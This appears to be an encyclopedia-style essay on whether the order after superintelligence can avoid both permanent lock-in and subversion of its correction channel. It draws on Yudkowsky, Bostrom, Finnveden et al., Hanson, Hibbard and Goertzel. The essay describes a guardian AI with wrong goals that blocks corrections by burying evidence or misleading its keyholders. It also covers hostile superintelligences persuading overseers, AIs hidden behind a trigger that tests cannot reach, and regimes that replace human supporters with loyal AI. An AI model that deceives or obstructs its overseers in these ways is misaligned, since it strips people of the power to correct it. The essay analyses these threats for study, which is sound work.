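# Friendly Transition: whether the order after superintelligence can avoid both permanent lock-in and hostile subversion

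## The dilemma and the premises it rests on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. An enhanced human brain could fit this definition as well as a computer could, though most people who use the word now mean artificial intelligence. The best-known argument that machines could become superintelligent comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a clever enough machine could improve its own design, that the improved machine would see more improvements to make, and that people would soon be far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

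If superintelligence is built, people will live alongside something far more capable than they are, and the basic rules of their world will have to hold against it. Whoever designs those rules will get some of them wrong, so people will want a way to change them, but any such method could also be used to attack them.

### Friendly AI, singletons and guardians

"Friendly AI" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI designed to be benevolent and to remain so as it modifies itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines the field as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers systems at that level and any level beyond it, so it rules out every safeguard that works only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false. The term describes behaviour, so an AI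 could be Friendly without feeling anything like human friendship.

Yudkowsky later explained that he capitalized the F in "Friendly" to distinguish his technical term from the everyday word. Kaj Sotala quoted this explanation in a comment on ChrisHallquist's post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012), along with evidence that usage had already drifted. Some authors meant any safe advanced AI, and others meant one particular design of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky himself, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), called Friendliness "the objective or thing-we're-trying-to-do", which leaves much unspecified. "Friendly Transition" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. It means a passage to a world with superintelligence whose resulting order protects people and serves them well.

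One candidate for the order after superintelligence is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A government of Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

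A guardian is an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, that enforces the basic rules of the order. It need not run people's lives. Bostrom imagined a machine that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable. Yudkowsky's version was the "Sysop", one underlying operating system for the whole solar system. Under a Sysop, he suggested, people who disliked interference might never notice any: they could use their own matter as they pleased, and only an attempt to build, say, a laser pointed at a neighbour's home would bring up an "illegal operation" error. (He added that the picture was far too human.)

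Yudkowsky wanted a guardian because he worried about what would happen if every new superintelligence set up its own separate domain. Most might be good, but with enough of them, one would eventually be an aggressor and devour everyone who lacked impregnable defences.

### Lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by what an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer could predict. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. An important feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a given time if the observer is notably uncertain before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is lock-in on this definition. So is the departure of many independent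 groups into space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by ability in *The Precipice* (2020), as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this approach because it requires deciding whose abilities count, which is hard in a world containing machines built to dislike certain changes. Under their definition, it is still lock-in if a guardian could easily repeal any rule but is certain never to want to. They acknowledge as a drawback that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current guess about the good society from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it still could.

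They also describe selective stability, in which an institution's values could depend on certain people's decisions "while allowing for no other route to be changed". They think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all but a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Much of the disagreement about a Friendly Transition is over whether anyone can build such an institution when one of the forces it must resist is a superintelligence.

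### A mistaken rule

Suppose a guardian enforces a ban on engineering viruses. The order's founders had a good reason for the ban, since one engineered plague could kill billions. But they made it too broad, and it also forbids the harmless modified viruses that doctors use to carry working genes into a patient's cells. So children die of an inherited disease that medicine could cure, and their parents and doctors ask the guardian to change the rule.

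Suppose also that the order has a correction channel, a procedure that lets authorised people change the guardian's goals or rules, or switch it off. The guardian adopts any amendment signed by seven of the nine keyholders, the people whose approval the channel requires. The doctors convince seven keyholders, the guardian narrows the ban, and the children live.

Now suppose someone wants to make a plague. He needs the same amendment, or one a few words broader, and the same seven signatures. The signed amendment that reaches the guardian looks much the same in both cases.

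Put generally, the argument runs:

1. A correction channel responds to certain inputs.
2. A hostile superintelligence can produce those inputs, or cause people to produce them.
3. So a hostile superintelligence can use an open channel for subversion, that is, to change the order for its own ends.
4. An order with no channel makes its errors permanent.

Every order either has a channel or lacks one. So every order is either open to subversion or stuck with its mistakes.

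Line 3 follows from the two lines above it, so the argument depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 1 rules out a tempting solution, although it looks trivial. The guardian could weigh reasons instead of counting signatures, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 design. His AI holds its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, and it treats whatever the programmers tell it as evidence about a target it may have missed. Such a guardian would regard the virus ban as a best guess and the dying children as a sign that the guess was bad. This improves on counting signatures, but evidence is also an input, and an enemy can fake a clinical trial. In a discussion under Althaus's post *LINK* (2011), the commenter jimrandomh called a similar openness to suggestions "a security hole".

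Human law has the same feature. In a comment on Wei Dai's post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), a lawyer remarked that law "is filled with backdoors—they are called legislators". The US Congress can pass a statute to undo almost any rule that judges have announced. Legislatures exist to make such changes, which is also why people spend so much money trying to influence them.

Premise 4 is less obvious than it looks, because bad rules do not usually last for ever. In a world of many states, families would take their children to a country without the ban, and the healthy patients there would embarrass the government that kept it. Bostrom notes that rivals can overtake a badly run state or intervene in it, its people can emigrate, foreign technology can filter in, and better-run societies can serve as models for reform. A singleton has no neighbours, so it faces none of these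 pressures. Bostrom writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", but adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce the danger.

Even then, premise 4 holds only if the guardian will not find and repair the mistake unasked. Yudkowsky describes a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would repair it, because it would do the Friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Founders who could build one would not need a correction channel, but they would have to be right that they had built it, since without a channel they could not try again.

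Subversion also ends in lock-in, because a hostile party that gets in through the channel for making changes has every reason to close it afterward. That would lock in the intruder's goals, which may well be worse than locking in the founders' mistakes. For example, an over-broad virus ban is terrible for some families, but a guardian that serves whoever wanted the plague is worse for everybody.

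### What "can" has to mean

The word "can" in premise 2 is ambiguous. In a weak sense, something can happen if neither logic nor physics forbids it. Anyone can guess a 256-bit cryptographic key in that sense, though the chance of doing so on the first try is about 1 in 10^77. If premise 2 meant only this, line 3 would be true but no reason for concern. The conclusion is alarming only if "can" means "can without unacceptable sacrifice and before being stopped".

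How much an attacker will risk depends on what it stands to gain. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *G* what the attacker gains from success, and *C* everything it spends or loses in the attempt, including any punishment. For an attacker that weighs gains against losses, the attack is worth making when *pG* > *C*. Whoever controls a guardian controls a civilisation, so *G* is enormous, and even a one-in-a-million chance of success may justify committing large resources. Deterrence therefore does little to prevent such attacks. The defences that matter are those that put success beyond the attacker's means, however much it is willing to risk, and those that catch the attack in time.

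The risk of subversion also depends on how long a guardian has to hold out. Suppose the chance of a successful subversion is 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which is 37 per cent after a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. Yudkowsky's deck of cards illustrates the same problem. But this calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of subversion over all future time is only about 18 per cent. These rates are made up, but a falling risk is plausible, since Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an institution could start with modest stability and become more stable over time. An open channel will almost certainly be subverted eventually if attack keeps pace with defence, but a long future alone does not guarantee it.

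Premise 2 also leaves the attacker two routes. The attacker can produce the inputs itself, by forging signatures or breaking into the guardian's machinery, or it can get the keyholders to produce them. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, thought technical security was the question worth asking. In a passage Wei Dai quotes, Szabo points to one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. If they exist, no computer of any kind can break a symmetric cipher built on them, and "it doesn't matter how smart the software is". Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, agreed about cryptography but argued that in every other field of security the economics seem to favour the attacker.

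Wei Dai also imagined a man who builds an impregnable fortress, but then gives up his goals in favour of an unfriendly AI's after it sends him an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument. He asked in what sense the man was secure. He concluded that nobody can say whether a person or a machine has been subverted without saying something about its goals, and that a full solution to security would be nearly the same as a solution to Friendliness.

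In the virus case, the attacker doesn't have to forge any signatures. Seven keyholders read a brilliant report arguing that the whole ban should be repealed, and they sign in good faith, so every cryptographic check passes. An attacker who can't forge signatures may still find it easy to persuade the keyholders.

### Three adversaries

"Hostile superintelligence" also runs together some very different enemies, and a safeguard that works well against one can make another stronger.

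The obvious enemy is Yudkowsky's "evil aggressor AI", a rival superintelligence outside the order, perhaps one that somebody has trained in secret. It starts with no access and has to gain it. A strong and suspicious guardian protects well against such a rival because the guardian is comparably intelligent and can examine every petition, including the clinical data behind a request to lift the virus ban.

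But the guardian's own goals may be wrong. Its designers may have meant it to protect people from plagues, while it actually tries to keep the number of engineered viruses at zero. When the doctors petition, such a guardian can obstruct them without breaking into anything, because it prepares the reports that the keyholders read. It can bury the trial results, or go on finding flaws in the petition for a hundred years. Its power to examine every request, which is useful against an outside rival, now lets it judge requests that conflict with its own goals. The natural remedy is to have the guardian carry out the keyholders' decisions without second-guessing them. This is close to what researchers call corrigibility, the property of an AI that accepts correction or shutdown by authorised people and does not resist or manipulate them.

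But a would-be dictator would also want an obedient guardian. Bostrom describes a state, an elite group or an individual that gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to take enormous resources. Such people might already be keyholders. Without forging anything or fooling anyone, seven of the nine could sign an amendment that exempts their own laboratories from the virus ban, and a week later another that makes their seats hereditary.

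Usurpers in the past needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse or change sides. Finnveden and his co-authors, explaining why future institutions could be very stable, point out that some regimes fell because essential supporters, such as the military, launched a coup or let one go ahead. They argue that a regime which gave those jobs to AI systems aligned with its goals would no longer face that danger. This would also remove one of the main checks on a bad regime.

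Even the choice of how many signatures to require involves a trade-off, because a higher number makes hostile changes harder but corrections easier to block. Capture means control of a keyholder or institution by a hostile party, through force, fraud, bribery or persuasion. If an amendment needs *k* signatures out of *n*, an enemy must capture *k* keyholders to change a rule, but only *n* − *k* + 1 to keep one. If seven of nine must sign, an enemy needs seven keyholders to lift the virus ban and three to preserve it. If all nine must sign, an outside rival has to win over everybody, but the guardian with the wrong goals can block every correction by misleading one person. Requiring only five signatures makes blocking harder but lets a clique of five rewrite the order.

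### Which premise each answer denies

Supporters of a permanent guardian with fixed goals deny premise 4, or at least argue that it does little harm. They think the founders can get the goals right, or can build a guardian that repairs its own mistakes, so that no serious error remains to become permanent. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, denies premise 4 differently. It proposes a temporary guardian that must hand over control within 200 years, so its errors cannot outlast its term. Those who prefer many independent powers to a single one dispute line 3, because an enemy who subverts one power's channel has not subverted the whole order. Those who would refuse to build or empower a superintelligence deny premise 2, because no hostile superintelligence would then exist to send the inputs. Advocates of a corrigible guardian deny premise 2 for the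 guardian itself, which they think could manipulate its keyholders but would not. Those who trust well-protected keyholders, slow procedures and secure machinery deny premise 2 in its strong sense. They accept that a hostile superintelligence might find inputs that work, but think this would take more resources than it can spare, or so long that somebody would stop it first.

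## A permanent guardian with fixed goals

The most direct answer to the dilemma is to build one guardian with good goals and let nobody change them, because a hostile superintelligence cannot misuse a correction channel that does not exist. Nobody else can change the goals either, including doctors with a just complaint. Supporters consider this a minor drawback because they expect the guardian to need no outside correction.

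Closing the order also makes it harder for a tyrant to take control. In 2008 Yudkowsky defended the idea of a singleton in a blog post, *Singletons Rule OK*. A commenter named Chris replied that any government with absolute power terrified him, and that sooner or later a tyrant would seize control of the singleton and nobody could then revive freedom. Another commenter answered that "Acton is for humans", meaning that power corrupts people, as Lord Acton observed, because of specific human tendencies that an AI need not share. That is a reason to worry less about a guardian becoming corrupt by itself, but a human could still seize control of it. A guardian that takes orders from nobody is a better answer to Chris, because a tyrant could control it only by choosing its goals at the start.

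### From the Transition Guide to the Sysop

Yudkowsky made the case for a single guardian in 2001, starting from what he called the Transition Guide, a Friendly AI so much more intelligent than people that it could affect the world in ways no group of humans can. The Guide would have to decide whether to acquire such power, whether to use it, and how. Yudkowsky thought it should become as intelligent and powerful as it could, as fast as it could. He argued that people rightly fear power in human hands because evolution favoured humans who abused it, but that a designed mind need not have that flaw. He added that his conclusion depended entirely on this claim, and that a Friendly AI would have to be able to judge the question for itself.

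He then considered what the Guide might build. One candidate came from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds. Everybody is free, rich and immortal, and the polises are at peace with one another. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why. Whether the peace could last depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage at the limits of technology. Nobody knows which does, so he considered both possibilities.

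If attackers have the advantage over defenders, the aggressor Yudkowsky feared will eventually appear among the polises and consume them. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards, where anyone who goes on long enough will turn up the ace of spades.

If defence is instead stronger than attack, outsiders can neither invade a polis nor rescue anyone from it. Its rulers could create trillions of conscious beings in order to torture them, and the neighbours could not intervene. Yudkowsky called such a place a "hell polis".

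These are extremes, and a commenter named Russell suggested a world in between, where a shield stops one attacker but not a hundred. A hundred neighbours could then aim star-powered lasers at the torturer and threaten to fire unless he stopped. Yudkowsky replied that they would not know what he was doing, since "Tortured souls are not detectable from surface albedo", the light that an object reflects. Russell answered that a healthy society could demand a checkable account of how everyone was using their resources. He may be right, but neighbours who could audit every computer in the solar system and burn the ones that failed would have most of the power of a Sysop.

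The Sysop, Yudkowsky's single operating system for all of human space, would deal with both the aggressor and the torturer. People could still found polises with whatever rules they liked, as "skins" running on top of it. But if someone wrote a skin that let him create and abuse another conscious being, the Sysop would intervene. Yudkowsky also sketched some property law, under which everyone alive at the time could take an equal share of the solar system, about a six-billionth, or stay on Earth. Nobody could create a new citizen without giving it enough matter and computing power to live on, because otherwise people could copy themselves into poverty within seconds. He offered all this as illustration and said it might be as wrong as a guess made a thousand years ago.

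He also did not want programmers to write the Sysop into an AI's goals. He saw a Sysop only as a means, with its desirability "contingent on its predicted outcome". He would have no reason to want one if someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop would not help. He listed claims that, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to set up many independent civilisations instead. One is that nobody can trust any single entity with power. Another is that relying on a single system is unsafe. A third is that a Sysop would cause more frustration to people who hate Sysops than hell polises would cause to their victims.

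The guardian's goals are fixed, but it may repeal any rule of the order, including the one that put it in charge. This weakens premise 4 of the dilemma, that an order without a channel makes its errors permanent. It also gives people who are unsure what is right a reason to start with one guardian. A commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* pointed out that a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall a wave of self-copying colonists once it has left.

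### Moving change inside the goals

A guardian that may repeal any rule needs a way to learn which rules are bad. In the 2001 design, it learns from its programmers, treating their statements as evidence. Yudkowsky expected it to cross a "Bayesian Boundary", the point at which it understands people well enough to predict whatever they would tell it. After that, their actual statements add no information, and the guardian should act on what they would have said, provided they would have said it for valid reasons.

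In the virus case, the guardian would foresee the doctors' petition, recognize that they were right, and narrow the ban before any child died. Because it would already know what honest doctors would ask for, a forged petition would fail, and a correction channel would help neither honest people nor attackers.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, extends this from the programmers to all of humanity. He explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposes that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of all humanity, which he describes as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster", had become better people by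 our own standards, and had spent longer growing up together.

To do this, the AI would model individual minds in as much detail as the question needs. It would predict how each person's views would change with more knowledge, more thought and the company of others going through the same thing, and it would act where the results agree. Agreement is not a headcount. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could cancel out a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted "no" to carry further than "yes", so that our distant future selves could warn us off a disaster but could not fill our lives with cheesecake for reasons we would find incomprehensible. (Before he finished the paper he had second thoughts about including these weighting rules in the starting design, because they might make it too hard to replace.)

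This arrangement has an advantage against the attack in which seven keyholders read a brilliant but misleading report and sign away the virus ban, because the report should not change what they would decide if they knew it was misleading. An attacker would have to alter people so deeply that no amount of knowledge and reflection would undo the change, or corrupt the AI's model of them. That may be possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that where persuasive AI systems are widespread, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they interact with most. An extrapolation has to start from people as they are, and an enemy could spend years manipulating them before it begins.

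Yudkowsky called the extrapolation an "initial dynamic" because its main purpose is to find out what people want to replace it with, which might be another superintelligence, a legislature or a constitution. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from December 2008, he wrote that the first AI's task was to "output new code that overwrites the current AI", choosing whatever code had the most coherent support across the species. He hoped for a guardian that would set up better rules, fade into the background like a law of nature, and shut itself down when nobody needed it, but he thought he had no right to program that in.

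"Fixed goals" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this proposal, since the founders fix a question whose answer may replace everything, including the question itself. Their choice still matters, because different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones. Yudkowsky saw this and was relaxed about it as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live".

He worried more about a simpler plan, in which the AI gives each person what that person would want on reflection. He argued that people could move from a collective process to an individual one but never back, because no single person's volition could rewrite the rules for how individuals affect one another. So the founders would have to get those rules exactly right on the first try.

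Yudkowsky admitted that the collective process could also end badly. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might agree that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The guardian would then permit the hell polis. Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he guessed that whatever humanity chose next would include a better list.

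### The last judge

Several checks guard against a bad extrapolation, and nearly all of them come before launch. If people's extrapolated wishes prove too chaotic, the young AI must leave the question open, call a programmer, or shut down rather than guess, so that the failure is visible and safe. The programmers may stop the project but may not adjust the outcome to their taste: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If one method fails, they may try another, but Yudkowsky allowed about three attempts in all, since programmers with hundreds of attempts could keep going until they found an outcome they liked. Choosing among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future.

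The final check would be a Last Judge, somebody chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. Yudkowsky was not sure that the finished theory would require one. This narrow role is a good defence against capture. A rival who bribed the judge could get a good outcome cancelled or a bad one approved, but could not write their own outcome into the AI, as they could by capturing seven keyholders who sign amendments.

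The judge would have trouble knowing what to veto. Yudkowsky thought that any good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify us, just as parts of America in 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists. He imagined a judge who sees infants growing into strange minds that never become human, their parents weeping, and wise philosophers explaining why this is right. The judge will throw away good futures if he vetoes whatever shocks him, but he will approve anything if he defers to clever explanations.

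The founders' last decision is to launch the AI, which they cannot undo. Yudkowsky required that the AI first show itself significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. After launch the programmers have no special role and no off switch, so the guardian has to catch any fault that appears only then without their help.

### Keeping a goal for a million years

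Rulers have tried and failed to build permanent orders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Finnveden and his co-authors attribute such failures to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology and rebellion. They argue that none of these would have to end an order run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime could also keep AI supporters loyal much more easily than human ones.

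The founders would first have to store their goal. A written constitution records little of what its writers would have thought about new cases, so the founders could instead store a whole mind, perhaps a copy of a human brain or an AI they had taught for a long time. Later generations could ask it for rulings. To stop the record decaying, they would keep many copies and correct any that differed from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of suffering a particular error before the next check. With three copies, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 billion. Machines can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step several times on different hardware and passing on the most common answer. For a calculation of *w* steps, this multiplies the work by only about log *w*. Copies kept far apart, on Earth and later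 in space, would survive earthquakes and meteors.

An AI has to learn in order to act, and learning might shift its goals even if the original is stored perfectly. So for hard cases, the institution restores the original AI, which has had no time to drift, tells it the facts and asks for a ruling. For important decisions, it restores several copies, briefs them in different ways and takes a majority vote. It frequently resets AIs with routine jobs to a tested state. AIs that need long experience work under supervisors who know less about the job and so have had less chance to pick up bad ideas from it.

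This works well against random errors but less well against an enemy. Voting cancels out random errors, but an argument that convinces one copy of a mind will probably convince the rest. Somebody also has to brief the newly woken judge. In the virus case, whoever controls the briefing could get the ban repealed without tampering with the judge's mind.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes some defences against corrupting arguments. Less-informed copies of the AI can read an honest summary of what better-informed copies have come to believe, and raise the alarm if those beliefs break a rule they never wanted broken. The institution can also check whether the copies' verdicts depend on the order in which they heard the evidence. If a subject keeps causing trouble, the institution can refuse to think about it, and build weak AIs to recognise the dangerous argument and keep it away from the others. In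 the extreme, it can halt all work on philosophy, and then on technology.

That might well keep the goal stable, but it recreates the dilemma inside the guardian. The argument that the virus ban is too broad could alarm the older copies. A guardian that refuses to consider it is safe from the man who wants a plague, but the children keep dying because the ban stays as it is.

Testing is also incomplete, because the institution can simulate most situations for an AI, but it cannot simulate an input it has no way to produce. For example, an AI might behave perfectly until somebody shows it the two prime factors of a certain enormous number, which are easy to check but infeasible to find. To guard against this, the institution would have to supervise the AI whenever something unprecedented happened, or read its internal computations well enough to find the trigger in advance.

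An institution with overwhelming economic and military power would still face danger from rivals. It would need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, building an equally powerful institution, or escaping to uninhabited parts of space. It could have a separate AI watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $400 a year after thirty years. Finnveden et al. doubt that this much surveillance would be needed.

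They conclude that such an order could last for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. This is a claim about feasibility, and it rests on large assumptions. It requires AGI, but not superintelligence. The founders must be able to give the AGI the goals they intend. The authors think people could learn to do this with enough time, since a dominant institution could use slow and inefficient methods. The institution must also already be dominant, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up, and must want to remain dominant.

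The authors also allow for exceptions. An alien civilisation might be stronger than ours when we meet it, usable resources will eventually run out, and some physical event might disrupt the whole universe. Their main uncertainty about attacks from within is cybersecurity, because one hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised. They say their arguments about storing goals and fending off rivals are solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of change. They are especially confident about stability for a few million years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating completely.

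The assumption of dominance matters most for a Friendly Transition. With it, the argument explains how a guardian could prevent a hostile superintelligence from arising, but not how it could defeat one that already exists. The paper acknowledges that an AI may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing, so the institution might have to prohibit any AI better than its own.

### Closed to everyone except the voters

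The guardian's stored goal could be a way of making decisions rather than a list of rules. For example, Finnveden and his co-authors say founders could preserve the goal that civilisation makes its future decisions democratically. A guardian with that goal could hold off coups, hackers and its own drift for a million years, and still narrow the virus ban soon after a vote. As they point out, people living under an institution that can prevent revolutions could still have the power to change the system by voting.

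Under selective stability, the guardian's instruction to do what the voters decide never changes, but almost everything else can. If this is possible, the order could resist subversion and still correct its mistakes. The founders also don't have to settle the future at once. They could make the world safe first, debate what they want for a few hundred years, and make their choices harder to change only as they grew more confident in them.

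Everything then depends on what counts as a decision, since an enemy could deceive the voters just as it could deceive the keyholders. The guardian could ignore decisions that people would regret if they knew more, but then it is extrapolating their volition, with all the risks of getting that wrong. Or it could take their decisions as they come, and the enemy will go to work on the voters. Selective stability still helps a great deal, since it leaves defenders with one route to guard instead of hundreds. (It also assumes that a superintelligent guardian would go on deferring to the voters, which is the problem of corrigibility.)

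### If the founders are wrong

Error-corrected copies preserve a bad goal just as well as a good one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a recent version of this objection. It argues that today's values have defects, that AI systems have already learned racist and sexist views, and that systems could carry such defects far into the future if they do not keep updating their understanding of society's values.

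Yudkowsky shared this worry. In 2004 he complained that everybody had a list of great moral principles to program into AI but nobody asked, "what if I got the Four Great Moral Principles wrong?" Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and he assumed that some of our own habits would look as bad to our descendants. He proposed extrapolated volition, in which the guardian looks for the point when people would realise with horror what they had been doing, and changes the rules now.

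That corrects mistakes in the rules, but it does much less to correct mistakes in the method for finding them. Suppose the founders define "knew more" in a way that gives far too much weight to the history of plagues. Every extrapolated person would then be terrified of viruses. When the guardian consulted them, a large majority would support the ban, and the guardian would see nothing wrong.

Yudkowsky had described this kind of failure in 2001. If an AI can doubt its goals but cannot represent a flaw in the structure it uses to judge them, the flaw is unfixable. His remedy was an AI that models how it came to exist and can ask whether its makers made mistakes in designing it. This is an improvement, but the AI would still have to answer using the judgement they gave it. He also insisted that programmers install this ability while they can still change the AI from outside, so even he wanted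 people to be able to correct the AI for as long as its design was in doubt.

### An act of war

The economist Robin Hanson thought the project would provoke conflict. He and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which they republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky understood Hanson to prefer a world of many competing AIs under ordinary law. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson objected that however abstract Yudkowsky's process was, it was still Yudkowsky's own preference, and Yudkowsky still meant to put the world under its control. Hanson said many people would see the attempt as "an act of war against them" and would not be grateful for it.

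He had explained on 29 November why such a perception is dangerous in itself. He wrote that a total war exists whenever any substantial group believes it does, because everyone then has reason to stop cooperating and race for a decisive lead. Most conflicts in our society take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely do the losers much harm, and he wanted the builders of new technology to stay within that system.

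Yudkowsky replied that a person who volunteers to cut a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as one who grabs the whole pie, though both are doing what they prefer. He said that by Hanson's logic, George Washington was a tyrant who happened to want democracy. As for war, he thought the technology was winner-take-all by nature, which need not involve combat. That situation could arise without anyone making a mistake, and getting out of it would be the difficult part.

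The pie example is a good answer to a charge of selfishness, but Hanson was predicting how other people would react, and they would have to trust whoever cuts the pie. Another commenter objected to the Washington example, recalling that Washington had crushed the Whiskey Rebellion. A government that discovers a secret project to build a permanent guardian cannot inspect the result of an extrapolation that nobody has run yet. It also has a strong reason to act at once, because it will have no chance to amend the result later. Hanson remarked that if the AI's rise took two years and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of. A commenter then asked what he would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the programmers added a clause of the insider's choosing.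 An insider who succeeded would have captured the founders before the guardian had any defences.

An open agreement would be a better reply to Hanson than secrecy. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that states with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. A guardian created this way would be more like a treaty than an invasion. But the relevant powers would have to agree before any of them won the race, and each would need to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalty to another. Finnveden and his co-authors consider this kind of coordination a much bigger obstacle to a stable order than the cost.

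### Who gets to choose the goals

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the Singularity Institute's (SIAI) approach left out politics. He was responding to Yudkowsky's 2001 work for the institute, which predicted that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be completely unworkable. Yudkowsky relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make AI Friendly. Hibbard thought history showed the danger of trusting anybody's good intentions.

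Hibbard argued that researchers would not be the ones choosing the goals. They might have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their work or read it in the public domain, and governments might seize it, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost five billion dollars, not five thousand. Corporations would give them the goal of making a profit, and governments the goal of gaining political and military power. The guidelines would not prevent this, because they used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without any rigorous standard, so an AI's owner could define them to suit itself. Hibbard wanted a strong public movement, regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

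Yudkowsky's practical worry was that if society outlawed AI research or treated it as irresponsible, the most advanced project would be far more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety. His 2004 paper also contains a moral reply about how much say the founders deserve. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present selves and to consult everyone in the world. They would give the same advice to an atheist American, who should therefore take it.

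This is a good rule for founders who want to be fair. Hibbard argued that such people might not own the computers, and large companies now build the most capable AI systems, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. But his remedy, regulation, is hard to combine with a permanent guardian. A regulator that discovers a fault needs a way to make the owner fix it. After launch, a closed guardian has no owner and accepts no fixes, so the public movement that Hibbard hoped for would have to win before launch.

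## Temporary guardians and interim governments

If nobody can correct a guardian after launch, its founders have only one chance to get everything right. An expiry date leaves more room for error, because the first order only has to keep people safe and free to think until they can choose a better one. Its founders need to know how to prevent plagues and wars for a while and how to make sure that this first order ends, but they don't need to know what a good future looks like.

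### The AI Nanny

Goertzel reluctantly suggested a temporary "AI Nanny" that would protect people from themselves and their technology while they worked out what sort of superintelligence they wanted. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and he agreed with critics who called his proposal odious. But he thought nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI of Yudkowsky's kind, and he worried about what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they teamed up with terrorists.

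The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a vast number of robots, along with factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its programmers would give it these goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence quickly;
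- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death, and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers;
- a duty to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance;
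- a duty to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it may have misread its goals.

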